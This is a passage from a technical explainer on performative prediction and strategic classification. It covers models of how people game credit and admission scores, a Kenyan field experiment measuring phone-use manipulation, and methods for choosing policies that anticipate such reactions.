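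If 60% of families never bought books, for instance, a bar of 100 would produce fewer mistakes than one of 140. A school that assumed every family would buy them would set the bar at 140 and turn away qualified children whose parents hadn't bought any. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that an operator choosing among plausible models shouldn't pick the one that imposes the largest burden. Their argument is partly moral and wouldn't persuade an operator with good evidence that nearly everyone does react exactly. The proof covers only cut-offs on a single characteristic.

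### Allowing for imperfect replies

The first property Jagadeesan and colleagues wanted in a better model is *aggregate smoothness*, which means that a small change in the policy changes the population's data only gradually, and agents don't crowd at the boundary. They proved that this property guarantees that there is a policy that is at least locally stable, meaning that small adjustments don't improve its fit to the data it produces. The guarantee holds even if some agents never react.

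The other property is an *expenditure constraint*, under which nobody spends more on changing her characteristics than a favourable decision is worth. It also reduces how much the operator has to learn. If the bank knows that the best cut-off lies between 600 and 650, it can ignore applicants below 550, who can't reach any cut-off in that range without breaking the constraint, and those above 700, who will pass whatever changes they make within it. With a single characteristic and some further assumptions, the number of observed reactions the bank needs falls with the square of the share of applicants who remain, so if a fifth remain, it needs about a twenty-fifth as many.

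The proposed model, *noisy response*, has both properties. Each agent responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the policy. If the real cut-off is 600, an applicant who acts as if it were 588 fails, and one who acts as if it were 611 does more than she needed to. The perceived policies are normally distributed around the true one, with standard deviation σ. This variation spreads out the crowd and fills in the gap. As σ approaches zero, the prediction approaches that of the standard model.

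People may make these errors even when the rule is published, because they misunderstand it or have imperfect control over their own behaviour. Jagadeesan and colleagues add the noise to the target people aim for because adding it to their final characteristics could make some of them spend more than acceptance is worth.

Noise also limits how much the data can change when the cut-off moves. If σ is 10, moving the cut-off by one point changes the probability of any event in the data by at most 5 percentage points. In simulations, noisier populations led to lower optimal cut-offs and a lower social burden.

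An operator can estimate σ by asking a sample of people what they think the policy rewards, without deploying anything. However, the guarantee is loose if the estimate is even slightly wrong. If the true value is 10 and the estimate is 11, the bound guarantees only that the chosen cut-off's misclassification rate is at most 46 percentage points higher than the best cut-off's.

Jagadeesan and colleagues tested noisy response only in simulations, so the evidence for it depends on how its general pattern compares with real data. The noisy response model also assumes that errors cancel out on average. Podimata describes a different model, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, in which people consistently give some characteristics too much weight and others too little. An entire population can then overshoot or undershoot together.

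### Replies that develop over time

A noisy agent still moves once and then stops, but real people may take several attempts to find out what works. A simple way to model this is with gradient steps, in which people repeatedly change their behaviour a little in whichever direction currently improves their payoff. In the phone example without interactions, the best reply is to send 3 more texts. Someone who closes half the remaining gap each month is sending 1.5 more after one month, 2.25 more after two and about 2.6 more after three. A lender that measured the reaction after one month would see only half of it.

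Small enough gradient steps lead an agent to the best response when the score is linear, but they may not when the policy uses a cut-off. Suppose a bank accepts applicants who score at least 600. An applicant who raises her score from 560 to 570 is still rejected, so her effort brings no benefit. If she learns only by trial and error in small steps, she will probably stop, even if moving all the way to 600 would have been worthwhile. Imitation avoids this problem because she can copy an accepted applicant without understanding the policy, though she may also copy things that made no difference to the bank's decision.

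To predict a best response, the operator must know what agents want, what they know, and how difficult or expensive it is for them to change. To predict gradual adjustment, it must also know how agents behave now and how quickly their behavior changes. Predicting trial and error requires knowing what feedback agents receive, and predicting imitation requires knowing whom they can observe. Adaptive agents may not need to know the policy. Game theorists often avoid specifying the exact learning rule by assuming only that agents are no-regret learners, whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight.

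Gradual adjustment also conflicts with the basic theory's assumption that D(θ) depends only on the current policy, because people may still be reacting to last year's score.

### Choosing a response model

An exact best-response model is most plausible when agents know the policy and control what it measures, as New York's teachers did. When people misread a public rule or can't fully control their score, a noisy-response model is a safer starting point. If they take months to react, the operator needs an adaptive model to predict when the data will settle. Most of these models also require an estimate of how hard each change is for agents, and past records alone are rarely enough to provide one.

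| Response model | What the operator needs to know | How the prediction can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a cut-off | Original characteristics, value of passing, costs | Expects a crowd and a gap that may not appear, and can lead to a cut-off that is too high |
| Best response to a linear score | Original behaviour, weights, cost table C | Mistakes in C or unnoticed differences in gaming ability distort the predicted shift |
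| Manipulation graph | Which changes are possible and what they cost | Misses any route to acceptance that the graph leaves out |
| Partial knowledge | Costs and agents' beliefs about the policy | Beliefs are hard to observe and may differ between groups |
| Noisy response | Costs and the size of the errors, σ | Misses errors that most people make in the same direction |
| Gradual adjustment | Current behaviour, speed of change, feedback or people observed | Mistakes an early reaction for the final one, or expects movement where agents have given up |

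## How can the strength of the reaction be measured?

A lender that wants to predict gaming needs numbers for its response model, such as how many more texts people will send if each one adds a point to their score. Its ordinary records seldom provide these numbers, because banks usually calculate a score from an applicant's recorded characteristics. Two applicants with the same characteristics get the same score, so the lender can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the characteristics.

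The earlier lending example with two groups shows the difficulty. The stronger group repays with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is its advantage without any policy and ε is the strength of the reaction. Suppose the bank has always used θ = 0.2 and 74% of the group repay. This would happen if μ and ε were both 0.2, if μ were 0.24 and ε were 0, or if μ were 0.14 and ε were 0.5. More records at θ = 0.2 can't separate these explanations, because all three imply the same repayment rate there. At θ = 0.3, however, they imply rates of 76%, 74% and 79%.

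It is safer for the bank to run both policies at once and assign each applicant to one at random, since a recession would then affect both halves alike. If the bank instead switched everyone to θ = 0.3, a recession that hit the weaker group harder in the same year might look like a reaction to the policy. If ε is 0.2, the stronger group's repayment rates under the two policies will differ by 2 percentage points. The bank would need about 3,750 applicants from that group under each policy for the difference to be twice its standard error.

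A secret lottery of this kind measures how a score affects repayment, but it can't measure gaming, because people can only game a rule they know or can guess. To measure gaming, the operator has to assign rules at random and tell people which rule they face.

### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran such an experiment in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that compute a credit score from how customers use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built a similar app that paid people according to their behaviour. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of their 2020 paper, reports that 1,557 people installed the app. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts and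 battery level.

Every Wednesday the app invited participants to accept that week's challenge before they knew what it was, so the offer couldn't affect who accepted. In a control week they received a flat payment whatever they did. In other weeks the app offered money for one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. (A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.) The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random. Most rates paid participants for the behaviour, but some deducted money for it. Participants could earn at most 250 shillings a week at first, and later 1,000.

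The researchers used the control weeks to measure each person's normal phone use, and the other weeks to measure how much payment changed it. In the response model described earlier, a weight of w changes a behaviour by w/c. If a payment of one cent per call leads to two more calls a week, the cost c is therefore 0.5. The researchers estimated c for more than 60 behaviours. The last column of this table gives the change the formula predicts for a payment of one cent per unit.

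| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Predicted change per week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

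Texts are cheap to send, and people can make calls more easily than they can get others to call them. Simple counts were also easier to change than complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day. The largest estimates, some in the billions, are best read as showing that payment had no measurable effect. They are so large partly because the estimation method pushes uncertain estimates towards the assumption that people can't change the behaviour at all.

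Some of the smaller estimates are also uncertain. In a direct comparison, each cent offered per text raised the number of texts by 24.5 a week, with a standard error of 16.1, so the data for texts alone are compatible with no effect. The number of people called during working hours rose by 0.50, with a standard error of 0.28. Taken together, the behaviours changed far more than chance would explain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people react, but weaker evidence of how much they change any particular behaviour.

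It found even less about how behaviours interact. Paying people for missed incoming calls seemed to make them send more texts, perhaps because they were asking friends to ring. But only 5.4% of these cross-effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers set all the interactions to zero.

People also differed in how easily they changed their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others did, but visible traits like this left most of the variation unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

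Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also used the experiment to check the response model's main assumption, that doubling a payment doubles the change. They report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this was roughly right for payments. Deductions seemed to have less effect, although few participants faced them.

### Fitting a policy to behaviour after the shift

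An ordinary regression chooses an intercept α and weights w that minimise the average of

(y − α − w·x)²,

where y is the quality the operator wants to predict and x is past behaviour. The *anticipating rule*, which Björkegren and colleagues call strategy-robust, minimises the average of

(y − α − w·(x + C⁻¹w))².

It replaces past behaviour with how the response model predicts people will behave once they know the weights. Because the lender can't observe a new applicant's gaming ability, the researchers averaged the error over many values drawn from their estimated distribution of that ability.

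A case with one behaviour shows what this does to the weight. Suppose that y equals x plus some unpredictable noise, and that x has a variance of 1. Once the lender puts a weight w on the behaviour, each person raises it by aw, where the gaming ability a also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to x. The lender can correct for the average rise by lowering α. The error that remains, apart from the noise in y, is

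(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the accuracy lost by giving a useful behaviour too little weight. The second term comes from differences in how much people game the score. A larger weight w makes people shift their behaviour further and makes each unit of shift count for more, so the resulting spread in scores grows as w² and the variance as w⁴.

Ordinary regression gives a weight w of 1, with an error of 1. Repeated retraining settles at a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The anticipating rule uses a weight of 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. Retraining lowers the weight because gaming has already made the data noisier, but it doesn't account for how a lower weight would also make people game less.

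The difference can be much larger. In the 2020 simulation described earlier, the policy uses three behaviours, and the best predictor of quality is also the easiest to manipulate. Ordinary regression gives this behaviour a weight of about 3, which raises the scores of people with a gaming ability of 10 by about 90 points and those of people with an ability of 1 by about 9. Björkegren and colleagues then refitted the regression repeatedly to all the data collected so far.

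| Policy | Weight on the easiest behaviour | Squared error if nobody reacted | Squared error after people react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.04 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| After 1 refit | 0.06 | 3.3 | 626 |
| After 2 refits | 0.17 | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| After 3 refits | 0.17 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| After 100 refits | 0.32 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| After 1,000 refits | 0.49 | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Anticipating rule, correct costs | 0.50 | 9.2 | 1.94 |
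| Anticipating rule, wrong costs | 0.66 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Wrong costs, then 2 refits | 0.56 | 10.7 | 2.5 |

After the first round, the behaviour that is easiest to game seems almost useless, because the records mostly reflect who is good at gaming. The first refit moves the weight to the other two behaviours, and people game those instead. Retraining eventually does nearly as well as the anticipating rule, but only after the lender has announced a thousand policies. Even if the anticipating rule assumes costs twice as high as they really are and no interactions, it avoids the two disastrous rounds, and retraining can then correct much of its error.

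The 2025 version changes the simulation so that each refit uses only the latest data. Retraining then never settles. After a thousand refits, its error is still 8,401 in one round and 1,101 in the next, while the anticipating rule has an error of 6.9. The anticipating rule's error was lower in the older simulation, at 1.94, partly because gaming ability was linked to the easiest behaviour, so manipulation carried some information. In both simulations, people react exactly as the response model assumes, so the results don't show how the rule would perform on real people.

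### Paying people to look like high earners

In the last stage of the Kenyan experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners or scored well on an intelligence test. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule or the anticipating rule, and either kept it secret or disclosed it. Participants who saw the rule also had a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing each behaviour. The standard rules came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and every rule used at most three behaviours.

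For income, the standard rule added 0.63 shillings for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The anticipating rule kept most of the payment for calls but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11. It ignored texts received and deducted 0.12 for each evening text, which participants found a little harder to manipulate.

When the rule was secret, people often guessed wrongly, and only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the targets went in the direction the rule rewarded. When the rule was disclosed, 75.4% did, although most of the individual changes were not statistically significant.

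To compare the rules, the researchers measured the typical gap between what each person received and what she should have received given her true characteristics. They used the root mean squared error, which is in dollars. These are the results for all targets together:

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed | Person-weeks when disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 1,246 |
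| Anticipating | $3.71 | $4.13 | 1,298 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. An operator who disclosed the rule and also switched to the anticipating method would have an error 9.3% higher than under the secret standard rule, with a standard error of 4.2 points. This figure was about 8% in the 2020 version of the paper. Disclosure raised the anticipating rule's own error by about 11%. In squared error, the measure used for the simulations, the disclosed standard rule's error was about 51% higher than the secret standard rule's, and the disclosed anticipating rule's was about 19% higher.

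When all the targets are combined, the anticipating rule's advantage under disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the researchers had only 90 person-weeks with the disclosed standard rule and 74 with the disclosed anticipating rule, too few to tell the two apart (p = 0.495). When the rules were secret, the anticipating rule had a slightly lower error, but this could also be due to chance.

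Several features of the test limit what an operator can infer from the percentages. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so even the secret rule was barely better than paying everyone the same amount. Most of the error had nothing to do with gaming, and gaming could reduce the accuracy of a better score by more. The researchers also chose targets partly because the standard and anticipating rules differed enough for them, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that these targets may be more sensitive to manipulation than randomly selected ones.

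A further weakness is that Björkegren and colleagues set the size of the spread in gaming ability partly by judgement. They first chose a value large enough to make the two rules noticeably different, and kept it after checking it against several weeks of results. The worked example showed that this spread is central, and when they left the unexplained part of it out of their model, the model predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody reacts. Another operator would need to measure the spread as well as the average cost of each behaviour.

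### Measuring a reaction without paying for an experiment

Few operators can pay more than a thousand people for half a year. A lender with many customers could instead make small random changes to the weights in its existing score, tell each applicant which weights apply, and compare how applicants behave. It has to vary the weight on each behaviour separately. Errors in the response model also matter more with this approach, because the lender never sees how people behave without incentives and has to infer this from the model.

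Estimating the costs doesn't require observing anyone more than once. Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly took one paid week at random from each participant and estimated the costs from those weeks alone. The estimates, averaged over the repetitions, had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full data. But the estimated advantage of people with technical skills varied so widely between repetitions that a single sample would have been almost useless for measuring it.

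A cut-off can sometimes take the place of a lottery. If a bank lends to everyone with a score of 600 or more, applicants at 598 and 602 are nearly alike, but only those at 602 get loans. If the applicants at 602 later fall behind on their other bills more often, the loan is a likely cause. This comparison measures the effect of a loan only for people near the cut-off. It also fails if applicants can push their scores up to 602, because the two groups then differ in how willing or able they were to do so.

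The bank can measure how strongly applicants react from the distribution of scores around the cut-off. The earlier example started with ten applicants at every score, and the policy brought 500 extra applicants to exactly 600. They must have come from the 50 scores just below the cut-off, so the bank can infer that approval was worth 50 points of effort. If only half of all applicants were willing to move, a crowd of 500 would mean that some had climbed 100 points. The bank could detect this because the scores just below 600 would be half full instead of empty. It still has to know how many people would have had each score without the cut-off, and noisy responses make both the crowd at 600 and the gap below it harder to measure.

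Surveys are cheaper still. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how much Kenyans would change their phone use for a given payment. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment, and they understated the differences between behaviours. For example, they implied that a call was about 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as a text, while the measured ratio was about 14.

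Even so, the survey helped with income, one of the two targets examined. According to the model fitted to the experiment, disclosing the standard rule for income would give an error of $3.88. Using the survey's costs would reduce the error to $3.64, and using the measured costs would reduce it to $3.59. For intelligence, the survey gave no improvement over the standard rule. These results are model predictions, since nobody put the survey-based rules into use.

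### Evidence from real programmes

Governments that can't observe income often decide who is poor from a list of possessions and household characteristics. In Colombia, local officials learned the rule that determined who was eligible for a social programme. Björkegren and colleagues report that Camacho and Conover found in 2011 that the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of people hiding assets, and of families borrowing and lending children.

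This is strong evidence that gaming can be expensive on a national scale. But a share of the budget depends on both how many people gained from manipulation and how much each received, so it doesn't measure how much effort a better score took or how quickly manipulation spread. Officials also learned the rule. If they changed the records themselves, the difficulty families faced in changing them would be a poor guide to the reaction, as the difficulty students faced was when teachers graded the New York exams.

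Banerjee and colleagues found a smaller effect in an experiment in Indonesia, which Björkegren and colleagues also describe. Adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to report 16% fewer of them in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. Hiding a television from an interviewer is much easier than giving it up, so an operator that relies on people's own answers is likely to face more gaming than one that checks what they own.

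There is less evidence about how quickly agents react. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. For most of that time, the lender's records might have shown little wrong. In Chile, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish let vendors learn how the inspections worked and get better at avoiding them. Both cases suggest that measuring a reaction soon after a policy starts may underestimate its eventual strength, but neither shows how quickly reactions typically change.

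### Do measured costs carry over to other settings?

The Kenyan study directly tested whether costs carry over from one policy to another. The researchers measured costs with payments for one behaviour at a time, then used them to predict the effect of rules with up to three. For the anticipating rule, Björkegren and colleagues predicted an error of $4.02 under disclosure and found $4.13. For the standard rule, they predicted $7.78 and found only $4.64. They correctly predicted that the standard rule would do worse, but greatly overestimated the difference. An operator could use costs measured this way to choose between policies, but should be wary of using them to forecast the damage from a policy that relies heavily on easily manipulated behaviours.

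Predictions for larger stakes extrapolate further from the model's evidence. The average payment under the disclosed rules was about $4 a week, similar to a typical Kenyan phone loan. But a borrower has to repay a loan, so a $4 loan is worth less to her than a $4 payment unless it also leads to larger loans later. At much higher rewards, the assumption that each additional unit costs more than the last may fail. One survey respondent said that if the payment per second exceeded the price of a call, he would call a friend and leave the line open all day. He might hardly react to a payment below that price, but once it rose above the price he would talk for as many hours as the rules allowed.

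The costs could rise or fall over time. Each offer in Kenya lasted less than a week, which gave people little time to discover new tricks. Björkegren and colleagues tried to compensate by asking focus groups for the best ways to manipulate each behaviour and discussing these methods with participants when they joined, but they couldn't include tricks that nobody had yet thought of. Prices also change. If texts become free, a cost estimated when people paid for each one will be too high. Björkegren and colleagues suggest calculating some costs from market prices, which would let an operator update them without another experiment.

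The participants were smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi and agreed to let an app monitor them. People who refuse monitoring may find gaming easier or harder than they did. A lender in another city could assume with some confidence that texts are easier to manipulate than incoming calls, since the reason is likely to hold there too. It would have less reason to trust the exact costs, and least reason to trust the estimate of how much gaming ability varies between people, because that depends on who its customers are.

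## How is a policy chosen for the world that follows the reaction?

To lower its performative risk, an operator needs to know how the risk changes when it adjusts the policy. The *performative gradient*, the slope of PR(θ), is the sum of two terms:

- the slope of the average loss when θ changes and the data stay fixed;
- the slope of the average loss when the data shift in response to θ and the forecasts stay fixed.

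If p(z; θ) is the probability of record z under D(θ), the second term is the average of ℓ(z; θ) times the slope of log p(z; θ). It is negative when raising θ makes low-loss records more common.

The biased coin with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25 shows how the terms differ. The stable policy, θ = 0.133, gives a forecast of 0.633 for x = +1. The squared error is 0.134 if the event happens and 0.401 if it doesn't. The event's probability rises by 0.25 per unit of θ, so the second term is 0.25 × (0.134 − 0.401), or −0.067. The calculation for x = −1 gives the same result. The first term is zero because a stable policy fits the data it produces as well as possible. Retraining uses only the first term, so it stops here, even though raising θ would lower the risk. At the optimal policy, θ = 0.2, the first term is 0.1 and the second is −0.1, so they cancel.

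The operator can calculate the first term from its current records. The second term depends on data from policies the operator hasn't deployed, and there are several ways to estimate it.

### Training through a response model

An operator with a response model can use its old records to estimate a policy's performative risk. To train a policy, it repeats this calculation while adjusting θ to lower the average loss, accounting for how each adjustment changes applicants' replies. If it simulated the replies but treated them as fixed when adjusting θ, it would only be retraining inside a simulation and would end up at a stable policy. The anticipating rule in the Kenyan experiment avoids this by including the predicted shift, C⁻¹w, in the error it minimises.

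Cut-offs make this adjustment difficult. If approval is worth 50 points of effort, an applicant who starts at 560 will raise her score to meet a cut-off of 600, 605 or 610, but she won't try to reach 611. The bank's decision about her stays the same until the cut-off passes 610, then switches from approval to rejection, so the slope before that point doesn't show that a change is coming. In 2021, Levanon and Rosenfeld proposed replacing the jump with a smooth curve during training. Podimata notes that they tested the method in experiments but gave no theoretical guarantee, and that other researchers doubt whether a smooth loss is realistic in the settings that motivate strategic classification.

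This approach needs no deployments beyond those used to measure the response model. But it provides no way to detect errors in that model until the policy is in use.

### Fitting a model of the data

A *plug-in method* estimates D(θ) from deployments instead of deriving it from what agents want. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version by Lin and Zrnic in which the operator deploys a range of randomly chosen policies, fits a model of D(θ) to the resulting records, and then finds the policy with the lowest performative risk according to the model.

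In the coin example, an operator who assumes that the probability changes linearly with θ can estimate the optimal policy by testing two policies. Suppose the operator randomly assigns θ = 0 to half the population and θ = 0.2 to the rest. Among people with x = +1, the event happens 60% of the time under the first policy and 65% under the second. Then μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, so the optimal policy, μ/(1 − 2ε), is 0.2.

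The result can be wrong for two reasons. *Statistical error* comes from a limited number of records, and falls by half when the operator collects four times as many. *Misspecification error*, which more records can't remove, comes from choosing a family of models that doesn't include the real D(θ), for example by fitting a straight line to a reaction that levels off.

A related method by Izzo and colleagues estimates both terms of the performative gradient and adjusts θ step by step. The operator has to know the general form of the data, such as a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with the policy.

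*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* covers an easier case, in which a forecast affects only the outcome of the person it concerns and not her characteristics. The operator then has to learn only how likely each outcome is for each kind of person under each forecast. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of graduating if her school predicts that she will, and an 80% chance if it predicts that she will drop out, because it then gives her extra help. If the school wants accurate forecasts, it should predict that she will graduate, since it will be right 60% of the time instead of 20%. It should predict that she will drop out if it wants fewer dropouts. The school can use the same fitted model for either aim, and can change its aim later without collecting new data, as long as the model is accurate enough for the new aim.

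Past records can support such a model only if similar people received different forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recommend recording the forecasts along with the outcomes.

### Trying nearby policies

An operator that can't model the reaction can still measure its effect on performative risk. It deploys two similar policies, compares their losses on the data each produces, and moves towards the one with the lower loss. The comparison includes both terms of the gradient, the direct effect of changing the policy and the effect of the agents' reaction, but the operator doesn't learn why the data changed.

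Small differences are hard to measure, however. In the coin example, the squared error is 0.2350 at θ = 0.10 and 0.2308 at θ = 0.16. The operator would need about 7,500 people under each policy for this difference to be twice its standard error. A policy with ten weights may also need eleven deployments for each step, one for the current policy and one to test a change to each weight.

The method also needs performative risk to have a suitable shape. If the risk is *convex*, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, then a policy that no small change can improve is the best one overall. A convex loss function doesn't guarantee convex performative risk, because the data also change with θ.

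*Outside the Echo Chamber*, by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, identifies a condition on the data that helps. It concerns policies that are blends of two others. For any such blend and any fixed set of forecasts, the average loss on the blended policy's data must be no higher than on a mixture of the two original policies' data in the same proportions. The coin satisfies this exactly, because blending two policies blends the probabilities they produce in the same proportions. Linear scores also satisfy the condition when everyone shifts by the same amount, provided that the loss is also convex in the records.

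Under this condition, the slope of performative risk increases at a rate of at least m − 2sε, where m, s and ε are the strong convexity, smoothness and sensitivity from the retraining theorem. The risk is therefore convex if ε is at most m/(2s). This is half the limit for retraining, so retraining can converge on problems where trying nearby policies fails.

Suppose μ is 0.05, ε is 0.6 and θ can be anywhere from −½ to ½. An operator inherits the policy θ = −0.3, which wrongly treats people with x = +1 as the weaker group. Small trials show that lower values of θ reduce the error, so the operator moves down to −½, where the error is 0.25. The error would be only 0.15 at θ = ½, but to get there the operator would first have to pass through policies that do worse than the inherited one. Retraining from the same start would settle at θ = 0.125, with an error of 0.234. The squared error is strongly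 convex in θ on any fixed data, but here the reaction is strong enough to make the performative risk concave.

### Using the whole distribution

When the risk isn't convex, the operator has to explore more widely. One approach treats the choice of policy as a *bandit problem*, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses an option and observes only the payoff of the one chosen. An operator observes more than this, because after deploying θ it has records from D(θ) and can calculate the loss that any other policy θ′ would have on them.

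Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use this information to limit what the risk of θ′ could be. The only unknown is how far the data would shift if the operator deployed θ′. If ε is the sensitivity of the data and K is the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit, then

PR(θ′) is within Kε × (distance from θ to θ′) of the loss of θ′ on D(θ).

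In the coin example with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, suppose the operator considers only values of θ from 0 to ½, so that K is 1. It deploys the stable policy, θ = 0.133, and observes an error of 0.2322. For every θ above 0.383, the lower limit on the error is higher than the observed error, so the operator can discard nearly a quarter of the range without trying it. An ordinary bandit method can't discard anything after one deployment, because it relies only on nearby policies having similar risk.

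The operator continues to deploy policies that might still be the best and to discard those that can't be. The method doesn't require convexity, and with enough rounds its final policy is close to optimal. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total excess loss over T deployments grows no faster than

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Kε)^(d/(d+2)).

d is at most the number of parameters in the policy, and can be smaller if few policies are nearly optimal. If people don't react, the second part disappears and halving the average excess loss takes about four times as many deployments. If they do react, it can take eight times as many when d is 1, and about 4,100 times as many when d is 10. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it suggests that a lender with ten weights and a year between deployments can't rely on this method alone. The operator also needs a safe upper limit for ε, because it may discard the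 best policy if it sets the limit too low.

### What should repeated decisions be compared with?

The excess loss in this guarantee is a form of *regret*, the difference between the loss an operator has suffered and the loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Ordinary regret calculates the second loss on the records the operator actually saw. *Stackelberg regret* calculates it on the records each policy would have produced. If zₜ(θ) is the record that agent t would produce under θ, the two definitions are:

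- ordinary regret: Σ ℓ(zₜ(θₜ); θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ(θₜ); θ);
- Stackelberg regret: Σ ℓ(zₜ(θₜ); θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ(θ); θ).

The two measures can favour different policies. This table shows the expected totals for the coin if the operator uses one policy for 10,000 people, again with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

| Policy | Total squared error | Ordinary regret | Stackelberg regret |
|---|---|---|---|
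| Stable, θ = 0.133 | 2,322 | 0 | 22 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.2 | 2,300 | 25 | 0 |

The optimal policy has ordinary regret because refitting to its records gives θ = 0.15, which would have fitted them better. An operator that minimises ordinary regret would therefore choose the stable policy, even though its error is higher.

The conflict can be worse in classification. Podimata reports that Chen and colleagues showed that in some problems, any method whose average ordinary regret goes to zero has Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The same is true with the two kinds of regret swapped. Standard online learning methods have guarantees about ordinary regret, so an operator can't assume they will work when people react.

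### When the predicted reaction is wrong

Optimising against a response model turns errors in the model into errors in the policy. Suppose the predicted risk of every policy is within Δ of its real risk, and the operator picks the policy with the lowest predicted risk. That policy may be up to Δ worse than predicted, and the optimal policy may be up to Δ better than predicted, so the real risk of the chosen policy is at most 2Δ above the optimum. If the earth mover's distance between the predicted and real data is at most η, then Δ is at most Kη.

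The harm from an error depends heavily on its direction. Suppose the operator knows from old records that μ is 0.1 but has to guess ε, and deploys μ/(1 − 2ε).

| Assumed ε | Chosen θ | Error if ε is 0.1 | Error if ε is 0.25 | Error if ε is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.2375 | 0.2328 | 0.2281 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.2420 | 0.2300 | 0.2180 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.3500 | 0.2750 | 0.2000 |

If the true ε is 0.25, guessing 0.1 adds 0.003 to the error, while guessing 0.4 adds 0.045. An operator that overestimates the reaction makes extreme forecasts and relies on people to make them come true.

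Underestimating gaming can do more harm than overestimating it. In the one-behaviour example from the Kenyan study, an operator that expects no gaming has an error of 1. If it assumes four times the real variance in gaming ability, its error is 0.37, compared with 0.29 if it uses the correct variance.

A *robust method* considers a range of possible reactions and chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad. If ε could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the robust choice for the coin is θ = 0.125, which keeps the error from exceeding 0.2375. But if ε turns out to be 0.4, the error is 0.228, when it could have been 0.200 with a different θ. Considering a wider range protects against more reactions but usually leads to a more cautious policy.

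Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld applied this idea in 2024 to operators that don't know how costly it is for people to change their characteristics. They showed that an operator that trains against one assumed cost has no useful general guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right, and gave an efficient way to minimise the worst-case loss over a range of costs. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another method, by Xue and Sun, that protects against errors in D(θ). For every policy, it considers all data distributions within a set distance of the predicted one. The operator still has to choose that distance, and the protection may fail if the real distribution is farther away.

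### When today's policy changes tomorrow's costs

Even a correct estimate of agents' costs may not stay correct, because the policy can change them. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, study a college that sets admission rules for two years in a row. It knows the first year's applicants' costs. Its first rule determines a range of possible costs for the second year, and it sees the actual costs before it sets the second rule. The college chooses its first rule to minimise

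(loss in year 1) + (loss in year 2 under the worst costs that the first rule makes possible).

The second loss assumes that the college will respond to those costs with its best available rule. In both years, it treats each applicant as if she had raised her score by the most that would be worthwhile for her.

The researchers simulated applicants using published figures on SAT scores and extracurricular activities. They compared a college that anticipates the effect on costs with one that ignores it. These are the averages per 100 applicants in each year:

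| | Anticipates the effect | Ignores the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, year 1 | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistakes, year 2 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulate, both years | 23.7 | 11.0 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate, both years | 15.7 | 41.1 |

The first college makes slightly more mistakes in year 1 and far fewer in year 2, because its first rule makes manipulation harder for the next applicants. But more than twice as many qualified applicants manipulate their applications, and the college's loss function doesn't include the burden this puts on them.

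The size of the benefit depends on the simulation's assumption that giving a characteristic more weight can make it cheaper to manipulate the following year. The researchers describe the opposite effect in real admissions, where demand for test preparation and its price fell after colleges made tests optional. A college would need to know which effect is stronger before using the method.

The calculation is also approximate. In a separate check, Alhanouti and colleagues found that their fast method took about 12 seconds and gave a total loss 24.5% above the optimum on average. The gap ranged from 8% to 44%, depending on limits that the operator has to set in advance. Finding the exact optimum took nearly five hours, but a college that sets its rules once a year could easily wait that long.

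### Choosing a method

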